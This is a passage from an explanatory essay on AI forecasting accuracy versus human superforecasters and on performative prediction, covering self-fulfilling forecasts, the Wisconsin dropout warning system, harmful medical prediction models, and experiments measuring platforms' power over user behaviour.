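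Good Judgment, which supplies clients with superforecasters' predictions, objects that the comparison was unfair. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them, although they do better in teams. The institute has had to estimate statistically how they would have done since then. It concedes that the estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, because GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

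It is reasonable to suspect that AI systems copy the market prices they are given, but human forecasters haven't been shown to beat those prices either. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none demonstrably beat the market price it had received. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecaster median.

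The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, because its human experts and bots answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered 99 questions about future events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. On its scale, 0 means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the spring 2026 questions, but the score was close to 0 because the bots tended to win by larger margins.

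The summer tournament was even closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time, and that others came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions reached only about four months ahead.

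Machines with no experience of life can forecast events well partly because they research so thoroughly. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. The forecaster now thinks that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than it once seemed, because a machine can replace much of it with statistics about similar cases. Such research and statistics don't require much insight into any individual, which helps explain why AI can match the best forecasters of events while digital twins still predict individual people poorly.

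### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans who work in teams and use simple automated tools. They thought that chance limits how well anyone can forecast such events, and that people are already close to that limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes both the prediction and the reason.

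As of December 2026, the prediction has narrowly held. The best test of it is the Metaculus tournaments, which set a team of professionals against a team of bots, and the professionals have not yet lost. ForecastBench suggests equality more than superiority, and the Metaculus Cup did not pit the bots against an expert team. All these contests also mix geopolitics with other subjects. But the gap between humans and bots shrank from about 20 points to almost nothing in little more than a year, and that trend gives no sign that the machines are about to stop improving.

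It is harder to assess whether machines will level off at the human standard of forecasting or surpass it. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for cinema takings, which may mean that little predictable information was left. The post argues that sport is a poor guide to everything else, because leagues deliberately keep results uncertain by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. It puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 per cent. That figure is a guess, but the objection about sport is good, and the next year or two of forecasting tournaments should settle much of the question.

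Even if AI systems never forecast better than people, they will change who can afford a forecast. A human superforecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Astral Codex Ten bought an AI forecast from FutureSearch for $8 and received it in five minutes. At that price, an institution can forecast thousands of small matters that would never have justified hiring an expert, and a slight advantage on each can add up. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, although the company's bot did not make the top five in the summer cup.

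### From test questions to every response

Line 1 of the argument requires a machine to make good conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen *if* someone takes a given action. Most tournament questions are unconditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts the blog consulted in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters.

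A correct conditional forecast can also mislead someone who acts on it. In the blog's example, the economy may be more likely to do badly in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections, because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already bad. The forecast would be right, but electing Republicans would not help the economy. To choose an action for its effects, a machine must predict what the action itself would change. Survey experiments test this kind of prediction because they assign texts to readers at random, and GPT-4 did well on them, which is some evidence that machines can make such predictions. But those experiments measure the average effect of a short text on people who have agreed to read it.

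They also offer a fixed set of answers, as do the tournaments, where the answer is a probability, a choice from a list or a number. Outside these tests, someone who receives an unwelcome letter from a bank can ignore it, telephone, hire a lawyer, tell a newspaper, or do something nobody at the bank has thought of. A person's responses also come one after another. If a machine could predict each response with 90 per cent certainty, and its errors were independent, its chance of getting ten in a row right would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and its chance of getting fifty right would be about half of one per cent. The digital twins are far less accurate than 90 per cent, even when they are given the possible answers.

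Most of the evidence on individuals concerns what people write in questionnaires, which may differ from what they do. It is easy to tick a box saying that one would apply for a job, but applying takes an evening and risks rejection. The twins were also worse at questions where one answer made a person look good, and seemed to prefer that answer. A company with records of what its customers buy and watch may predict their next purchase much better than any twin predicts their opinions. But predicting habits in familiar circumstances is easier than predicting what people will do when they discover that someone is trying to direct them.

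In nearly all these tests, the people concerned either never saw the forecast or had no reason to act on it. The participants in the twin studies did not know what their twins had answered, and a Metaculus bot's forecast of Tesla's deliveries does not affect how many cars the company delivers. A borrower who learns that her bank expects her to default may cut her spending to prove the bank wrong or give up trying to pay, and the scores do not measure how well a machine would predict her reaction.

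## What happens when a forecast changes what it forecasts?

A public forecast can cause or prevent the event it predicts. Accurate public forecasts are still possible. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will be right after everyone has reacted to it. But the forecaster may be unable to find that forecast, and even an accurate forecast can do a great deal of harm.

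### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, he thought that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so turn out wrong. For example, if a respected institute announces that wheat will be scarce and expensive next year, farmers will plant more and the price will fall. Morgenstern thought forecasts about nature were different, since forecasting a storm doesn't change its path.

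One of his examples came from Sherlock Holmes. Holmes can try to escape Moriarty by taking the train to Dover, but Moriarty will expect this and catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can anticipate that too, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover after all, and so on without end. MacKay's super-observer faced a similar regress when he tried to allow for the effect of his own forecast.

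The American sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite danger in 1948, coining the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his parable, a bank is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, notes that Merton mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination and that later writers kept rediscovering it under other names. The philosopher Karl Popper called it the Oedipus effect, after the Greek king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy that he would kill his father. As a result, he did not recognise his father when they met, and killed him.

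By Merton's definition, the belief must be false at first. If the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would have been an ordinary correct prediction. Once the bank has collapsed, it may be hard to tell whether it was already insolvent when the rumour began.

### Who reacts to the forecast

Merton's depositors reacted to the forecast themselves. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies forecasts that influence outcomes by determining what someone else does, as when a lender acts on a credit score.

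*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a bank that predicts which customers will default. If the bank charges risky customers a higher interest rate, their payments rise and more of them default. The bank could account for this by predicting each customer's risk separately for each interest rate. Customers who learn how the model works and rearrange their finances to look safer are harder to deal with, because the patterns in the bank's old records then stop holding. Similarly, if a model treats the number of books in a home as a sign that a child will do well at school, parents may buy books that nobody reads.

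A forecast of this kind can fulfil or defeat itself, depending on how the decision-maker responds. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, so that staff can follow them up and keep them well. If the follow-up works, the forecast turns out false. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may respond to a bad forecast by withdrawing life-saving treatment, which may make the forecast come true.

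### Why some forecast usually stays true

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which considered price forecasts, and the American social scientist Herbert Simon replied in a paper on election forecasts. Simon worried that voters might desert a candidate whom the polls showed losing (the bandwagon effect) or rally to that candidate out of sympathy (the underdog effect). All three found that a forecaster could in principle allow for people's reactions and still publish a correct forecast.

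The proof is short. Let p be the published forecast, some number between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. R is the response function. A forecast stays true if R(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point. Now consider how far the outcome exceeds the forecast:

d(p) = R(p) − p.

Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so d(0) = R(0) cannot be negative and d(1) = R(1) − 1 cannot be positive. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, then d is continuous too. A continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero at some point, so d(p) = 0 for some forecast p from 0 to 1. There R(p) = p, and the forecast is correct. On a graph, R is an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must touch the square's rising diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

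Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their savings this week. A fifth of them need the money anyway, and each extra percentage point in the forecast frightens another half a percentage point of them into withdrawing. The response function is then

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p,

and setting R(p) = p gives 0.5p = 0.2, so p = 0.4. If the newspaper predicts that 40 per cent will withdraw, 40 per cent will.

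The newspaper can find this figure without knowing the formula. Suppose it begins by predicting that nobody will withdraw, and then each week predicts the previous week's outcome. If the depositors react in the same way every week, its forecasts will be 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on. The distance from 0.4 halves each time, because any change in the forecast changes the outcome by half as much.

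The response function in this example is a small piece of what line 1 of the argument about the all-predicting machine requires, since it gives the response to every forecast the newspaper might publish. Even a newspaper that knew the function perfectly could not empty the bank by publishing forecasts, because the outcome is always between 20 and 70 per cent. If the newspaper also wants its forecast to be right, it can publish only one.

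Other response functions have several fixed points. Suppose depositors ignore small withdrawals but panic at large ones, so that R(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent would then all come true. If the newspaper starts at 40 per cent and keeps correcting itself, its forecasts fall to 35 per cent, then 28, and continue towards 0. If it starts at 60 per cent, they rise towards 100. This is close to Merton's parable, in which the same bank would have survived if the rumour had been different. A forecaster who knows that two forecasts would both come true can choose either without losing accuracy.

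### When re-forecasting fails

A forecaster who keeps correcting the last forecast may never reach a fixed point, even if one exists. Suppose drivers avoid a road in proportion to how busy a navigation service says it will be, so that a forecast of p produces traffic of R(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct. But if the service predicts an empty road, the road fills, so next time the service predicts a full road and the road is empty. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The corrections approach the fixed point only if a change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the outcome.

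If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a health ministry will order vaccines if forecasters put the chance of an epidemic at 50 per cent or more, and the vaccines are certain to prevent an epidemic that would otherwise certainly occur. Any forecast below 50 per cent is too low, because the ministry orders no vaccines and the epidemic happens, while any forecast of 50 per cent or more is too high, because the vaccines prevent it. A forecaster who keeps correcting the last forecast alternates between 0 and 100 per cent. If one measures error by squaring the difference between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is exactly 50 per cent, although it is 50 percentage points too high.

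Jumps like this are more likely when one person or office makes the decision. If a million depositors each have their own threshold for withdrawing their money, and these thresholds are well spread out, a slightly more alarming forecast will make only a few more of them withdraw. A ministry with a rule has a single threshold, as does the contrary voter in the referendum. This makes it easier to find a correct public forecast for a crowd than for one stubborn person.

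Economists have disagreed about how far the 1954 result extends. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that in most cases of self-defeating forecasts, at least one correct forecast exists in principle. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may choose partly at random can always achieve calibration, even if the response function jumps, but the resulting forecasts may be useless.

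### From one forecast to a whole model

The 1954 results concern a single number that everyone hears, but a bank or video platform uses a model that makes a separate prediction for each of millions of people. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced a theory of such models, which they called performative prediction.

In ordinary machine learning, engineers choose the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed body of data. They assume the data would have been the same whatever model they chose. The new theory drops this assumption. Let θ stand for the settings that define a model. The *distribution map* D assigns to each model the data that would result from using it, so D(θ) describes what people would be like and how they would behave if θ were in use. It does for whole models what the response function does for single forecasts. The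 model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it would itself bring about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on one case. The model appears twice in this formula, because it makes the predictions and also influences the behaviour it has to predict.

A model can therefore be the best in two senses. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it has produced, so engineers who retrained it on those data would get the same model back. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

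An example adapted from the 2020 paper shows the difference. Suppose half of a platform's visitors are cooking fans. In a neutral position on the page, a cooking video attracts 70 per cent of the fans and 30 per cent of the others. But the platform shows the video more prominently to people it expects to watch. Each percentage point the forecast is above 50 raises the share who watch by a fifth of a point, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount.

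| Model | Forecast for fans | Fans who watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the platform used forecasts | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Each forecast for everyone else is 100 per cent minus the forecast for fans, so the stable model gives them 25 per cent and the optimal one 17 per cent. If the platform keeps retraining the original model, its forecast for fans rises from 70 per cent to 74, then 74.8, and soon settles at 75, where it is exactly right. The optimal model exaggerates, but its average error is lower than the stable model's because its forecasts make both groups more uniform and so easier to predict. Giving fans 83 per cent pushes more of them to watch, and giving the others 17 per cent discourages some of them.

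### When retraining settles down

The 2020 paper also proves when repeated retraining will reach a stable model. The condition is

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly people react: it is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the average error rises as a model moves away from the best one, and β measures how strongly a change in the data can affect the choice of model. Retraining settles on a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough compared with how firmly the data pin down the best model. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so after k rounds the distance is at most (εβ/γ)^k times its starting value.

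With squared error, β and γ are both 2. For the newspaper's forecasts, ε is 0.5 because each change in the forecast moves the outcome half as far, so εβ/γ is 0.5 and the error halved every week. For the drivers who avoided busy roads, ε was 1, so the condition failed.

If reactions are any stronger than the condition allows, or the error function lacks the required shape, retraining never settles in some cases. The researchers also simulated a bank that repeatedly retrained a credit-scoring model on real financial records while its customers adjusted their finances in response. The model settled within a few rounds when customers reacted weakly, but never settled when they reacted strongly. The customers' reactions came from a formula, so the test does not show how strongly real borrowers react.

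### Learning and steering

In their survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate learning from steering with a simple piece of algebra. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a model that might replace it, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for θ's average error on the data that φ has brought about. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the brackets is the error θ would make in predicting people as they are now. The bracketed term is how much that error would change because θ changes people. A platform reduces the first by learning about people and the second by steering them.

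Suppose the video platform now uses the stable model and considers switching to the optimal one. If visitors' behaviour stayed the same, the new model would do worse, with an error of 0.194 instead of 0.188, because it predicts 83 per cent when the true figure is 75. But switching would make visitors more predictable, so the bracketed term is −0.011 and the total error is 0.183. The platform would predict better without having learned anything about cooking fans. How far a real platform could reduce its error this way depends on its performative power, a measure of how much it can change people's behaviour by changing its predictions.

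Steering of this kind is hard to do well, however. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a firm can check whether a model is stable by using it and looking at the resulting data. To know that the model is optimal, the firm would have to know how people would behave under every other model, including those it has never tried. Line 1 of the argument requires the same knowledge. A firm that knows much less can still end up with a stable model by retraining on the resulting data, and it may unintentionally influence its customers a good deal along the way.

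The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so the same model always produces the same behaviour, however often the firm has used it. But people who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next one, and researchers have begun to extend the theory to populations whose past affects how they react. The data can also be incomplete. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works on the subject, point out that a bank which rejects risky applicants collects records only on the loans it approved, so it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

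### Polls and school warnings

We can work out mathematically what would follow from a given response function, but we have to observe people to learn how they respond. For election forecasts, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* tested Simon's two effects with a survey experiment. Voters who learned that a party was gaining in the polls became more likely to vote for it. There was weaker evidence that a party lost votes when voters learned it was falling in the polls, and no evidence of an underdog effect. These results suggest that polls shift votes in the direction of the forecast. But the experiment measured how people answered a survey rather than how they voted, and Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published findings differ on how strong the two effects are.

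Wisconsin has provided an unusually large test outside the laboratory. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran an early-warning system that used more than 40 facts about each pupil in the middle grades to predict whether they would finish high school on time. Its designers wanted schools to help the pupils labelled high-risk, so that they would graduate on time despite the forecast. For *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils to see whether the system worked.

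The system was good at sorting pupils by risk. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group. But we can't tell from those figures whether a high-risk label helped anyone, because the pupils who received it were already less likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff between two labels. A pupil got the high-risk label if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin of error, fell below 0.785. Pupils at 0.784 and 0.786 are practically alike, so any sudden difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label.

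Classifying a pupil as high rather than moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Classifying one as moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 5 points would be valuable, roughly the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile in the state and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. A randomised trial by the US Department of Education, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, gave a similarly modest result. After a year, schools with an early-warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

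The Wisconsin scores were also far too pessimistic. White pupils with an actual 80 per cent chance of graduating got scores of around 0.35. Forecasts would look too pessimistic if schools had used them to help pupils graduate, but the label's estimated effect is much too small to explain a gap of 45 points. Most of the gap was probably error. Non-White pupils with the same chance scored about 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the White pupils first.

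Such informative forecasts may have changed so little partly because the schools did not know what to do with them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no set instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools used them. Perdomo and colleagues suspect a deeper problem. Just five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts, and they argue that Wisconsin could have chosen pupils to help just as well from information about their schools and districts, without forecasting individuals. Finding the pupils at risk was comparatively easy, but a state with no effective way to help them has very little control over whether they drop out.

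### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

In medicine, the accuracy of a forecast can hide the harm it does. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with good prospects. The model correctly gives worse prospects to patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

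In an invented example, 70 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 per cent of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months when everyone receives radiotherapy. Once the hospital uses the model, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated and their survival rate falls to 35 per cent. The difference between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points to 35, so tumour growth predicts survival better than before. A hospital that checked only how well the model told survivors from non-survivors would conclude that it was a success.

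Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. If doctors give extra treatment to patients a model flags as high-risk and it works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's. The model then appears to get worse, and the hospital might scrap it even though it was saving lives.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a theorem about calibration. In the simple setting they study, suppose a model is well calibrated on old records and stays well calibrated after doctors start using it to decide on treatment. Then it has made no difference to any group's outcomes. Either the patients get the same treatment as before, or the treatment has no effect on them. This is consistent with the newspaper whose forecast of 40 per cent came true, because that forecast was right only once the newspaper had published it. It would have been wrong about a week in which the newspaper predicted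 no withdrawals.

These results come from proofs and simulations, not patient data. The simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling forecasts without assuming extreme treatment effects, so it is plausible that some hospitals have them, but the results don't establish how many do.

Such forecasts would also be hard to discover from a hospital's records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model used to decide who gets a scarce machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If the model predicts that patients who have had a stem-cell transplant have less than a 10 per cent chance of survival, they don't get the machine, and more of them die. If the machines later improve enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses the machines on them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that some of these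 forecasts change only how a patient dies. A patient whose doctors withdraw treatment because of a bad forecast might have died anyway, and the record looks the same whether or not they would have. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best way to find out what a model does is to give it to some doctors and not to others, chosen at random, and compare how their patients fare.

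## If the forecasts keep coming true, is the forecaster in control?

A forecaster whose predictions always come true may control events, influence them without meaning to, or have no effect on them, and its record isn't enough to tell which. To find out, someone has to change the forecasts, or what the forecaster stands to gain from them, and see whether events change too.

### Foresight, influence and control

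Astronomers who forecast an eclipse have foresight without influence, as Halley did with his comet.

A short-video platform sent its users "sleep reminders" to reduce late-night viewing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports from a large field experiment that the reminders instead increased late-night engagement by 14.75 per cent and total use of the platform by 2.18 per cent. The effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended, because the recommendation algorithm had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and its new recommendations reinforced their late-night viewing. The platform influenced its users' behaviour without controlling it, because it did not foresee the effect of the reminders.

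A person can also influence an outcome and foresee it without aiming at it. A dentist knows that drilling will make a patient flinch, but doesn't drill for that reason. Similarly, the newspaper that correctly forecast 40 per cent withdrawals from a bank knew that its forecast would frighten some depositors, but it chose that figure only because it would be right.

Control requires an aim but not foresight. A thermostat controls temperature without forecasting anything, and the video platform could have tried fifty different reminders and kept the one that got the most people to go to bed.

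| Case | Foresees the outcome? | Changes the outcome? | Acts for the sake of that change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomer and eclipse | Yes | No | No |
| Platform and late-night viewing | No | Yes | No, it wanted the opposite |
| Dentist and flinch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat and temperature | No | Yes | Yes |

### A forecaster that looks like an observer

A forecaster who strongly influences events can have the same kind of record as an astronomer, whose predictions don't affect the planets. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that some forecast usually stays correct after people react to it, but not how to find it. In 2025, Perdomo proved that a forecaster can find calibrated forecasts efficiently without knowing how people react, however erratic their reactions are. In many cases this is about as easy as ordinary machine learning, where the forecasts don't affect the outcomes.

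The standard is stricter than ordinary calibration. An auditor draws up a list of tests, and each test c gives every case a weight between −1 and 1, depending on the facts x about the person and the forecast p. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster passes if, for every test on the list,

the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) lies between −ε and ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. For example, a test might give weight 1 to women over 60 whose forecasts are near 30 per cent, and 0 to everyone else. It would then check whether the event happened to about 30 per cent of those women.

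One method that passes such tests, K29, needs only its own past errors. Suppose that in similar cases the event happened more often than forecast when the forecast was 60 per cent, and less often when it was 70. K29 then picks a forecast between the two, where the past errors balance. After many rounds, the finished forecaster handles each new case with a rule chosen at random from those K29 used along the way. With 100 tests and a million past cases, Perdomo's formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the average error will be no more than about 0.02 on every test.

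K29 keeps its errors small even if people see each forecast before they act and try to make it wrong. Scriven's contrary chooser might act only when the forecast chance of her acting is 50 per cent or less. K29's forecasts will then be sometimes just above 50 per cent and sometimes just below, and she will act about half the time. Although she has defied every forecast, the record is calibrated and contains no sign of her resistance. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a forecaster predicted the resistance.

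Outcomes under such a forecaster look as if they were drawn at random from the forecast probabilities. Perdomo writes that someone who studied them might conclude that the forecaster was not influencing anything and was "just a great predictor." The forecaster is also performatively stable if the auditor's list includes the right tests. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stability to an echo chamber, in which nothing we hear challenges what we already believe.

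Perdomo gives an example in which this impression is badly wrong. The probability of an event, g(p), is always one percentage point away from the forecast p:

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5,

g(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

In a hypothetical village, traders decide whether to hold the weekly market after hearing an oracle forecast the chance that it will take place. Whatever the oracle forecasts, the true chance is a percentage point higher or lower. Each week the oracle tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 50 per cent or very slightly more. The market takes place in 51 per cent of the weeks with the lower forecast and about 49 per cent of the weeks with the higher one, so the errors cancel. An auditor who separated the two forecasts could notice the discrepancy, but Perdomo's tests can't detect it because they have to be continuous in the forecast, which means that they treat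 almost identical forecasts almost identically. Anyone who rounds the forecasts to whole percentages will also find them perfectly calibrated.

Forecasts of 0.5 are nevertheless about as inaccurate as forecasts can be in this village, with a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the market takes place. If the oracle announced 0 every week, nearly all the traders would stay at home and the market would take place in only one week in a hundred. The squared error would be 0 in ninety-nine weeks and 1 in the other, for an average of 0.01. Announcing 1 every week would be equally accurate, because the market would take place in ninety-nine weeks out of a hundred.

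The oracle has the same power whichever forecast it gives, since it can always move the chance that a market takes place from 1 per cent to 99. It looks like someone reporting on a coin toss when it says 50 per cent, but nearly omniscient when it says 0. If it says 0 because it dislikes markets, it controls whether they take place.

### How to tell the difference

Collecting more records of the same kind often doesn't help. Suppose a bank predicts each customer's risk from their income and charges more interest the higher the risk. Poorer customers default more often, but the bank can't tell from its records whether this is because they are poor or because their loans cost more, since customers with the same income all pay the same rate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that when forecasts follow a fixed rule like this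 one, the data do not in general determine what effect the forecasts had. The effect can become measurable if the forecasts are partly random or come in a few coarse grades, like the labels for Wisconsin pupils, provided someone recorded the forecasts along with the outcomes.

The simplest experiment is to withhold some forecasts at random. The oracle could write down a forecast every week and toss a coin to decide whether to announce it. If the unannounced forecasts are as accurate as the announced ones, and the market takes place equally often in both sets of weeks, the oracle is probably just a good observer. If only the announced forecasts are accurate, announcing them has been making them come true.

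One can also vary the forecasts. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving each person a forecast of "yes" or "no" by the toss of a coin and then checking whether outcomes differ between the two groups. If the event happens to a fraction a of one group and b of the other, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

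where 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. If the forecast changes the chance of the event from 30 to 70 per cent, 12 people in each group are enough. A change from 50 to 55 per cent takes about 770, and a change from 50 to 51 per cent takes over 19,000. Even these numbers are too low for a reliable test. They are the sizes at which the expected difference only just reaches the threshold, so a test would miss a real effect about half the time.

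Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given number of people. Such effects can still be important. A forecast that changed the vote of one person in a hundred would be very hard to detect in an experiment, but it would change a million votes in an election with 100 million voters.

The test has other weaknesses. It assumes that a forecast affects everyone in the same way, so it could miss a school label that encouraged half the pupils and discouraged the other half. Forecasts also spread, so a depositor who receives none may hear about one from a neighbour. In medicine, running the test may be unethical because doctors might stop trying to cure a patient who was randomly given a bad forecast.

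Even a clear result would show only influence. Testing for control means changing what the forecaster stands to gain and checking whether the outcomes change to match. In the bank example, depositors ignored small withdrawals but panicked at large ones, so a forecast of either 0 or 100 per cent would come true. Suppose the newspaper's owner bets that the bank's shares will fall, and the forecast switches from 0 to 100. The newspaper's record stays perfect, but it now seems to be choosing its forecasts to cause a run. If the forecasts stay the same whichever way the owner bets, it probably isn't. One switch could be a coincidence, so a tester would need to change the stakes several times and in different directions. An AI system's engineers can do this by altering its objective, but outsiders usually have to wait until the company changes how it makes money.

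### Measuring power over clicks

It is possible to measure how much a company *could* change people's behaviour without knowing what it wants. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = max over f of [ (1/|U|) × Σ E dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ],

where the sum runs over every person u in a population U. Here z(u) is what the person does now, z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f, such as using a new ranking, and "dist" is the distance between the two. E stands for the expected value, because behaviour is partly random. The formula averages these distances over everyone and then takes the action with the largest average.

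Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of news a day, and would watch 10, 35 and 15 under a different ranking. Their viewing times differ by 0, 15 and 15 minutes, an average of 10, so the platform's power over news viewing is at least 10 minutes per person, even though their total viewing is the same. The power could be greater, because some other ranking might change their viewing more.

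A platform that knew its users perfectly but couldn't change what they did would have no performative power. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little from steering its users and does nearly as well by learning from the data it has. In their model of a market, a monopoly that can treat each user differently has the most power, while two firms with interchangeable services may have none, because users can leave. This suggests that competition may protect people from a company that predicts them well, even if they remain just as predictable.

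Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power in practice in *An engine not a camera*. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. Some arrangements left the page unchanged, while others swapped two of the top three results or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search query. The researchers excluded each participant's first four days, in case people behaved differently while they were still conscious of taking part. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they collected 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable.

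On Google, the top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, well over half its clicks. For searches that produced a shopping box, a lower place combined with advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If we treat a ranking as a forecast of what people will choose, several incompatible forecasts came true, and the click records would have seemed to confirm any of them. But Google's own first choice attracted more clicks at the top than its second or third choice did when the extension put them there. Google's ranking was right partly because Google knew what people wanted and partly because people click on what comes first.

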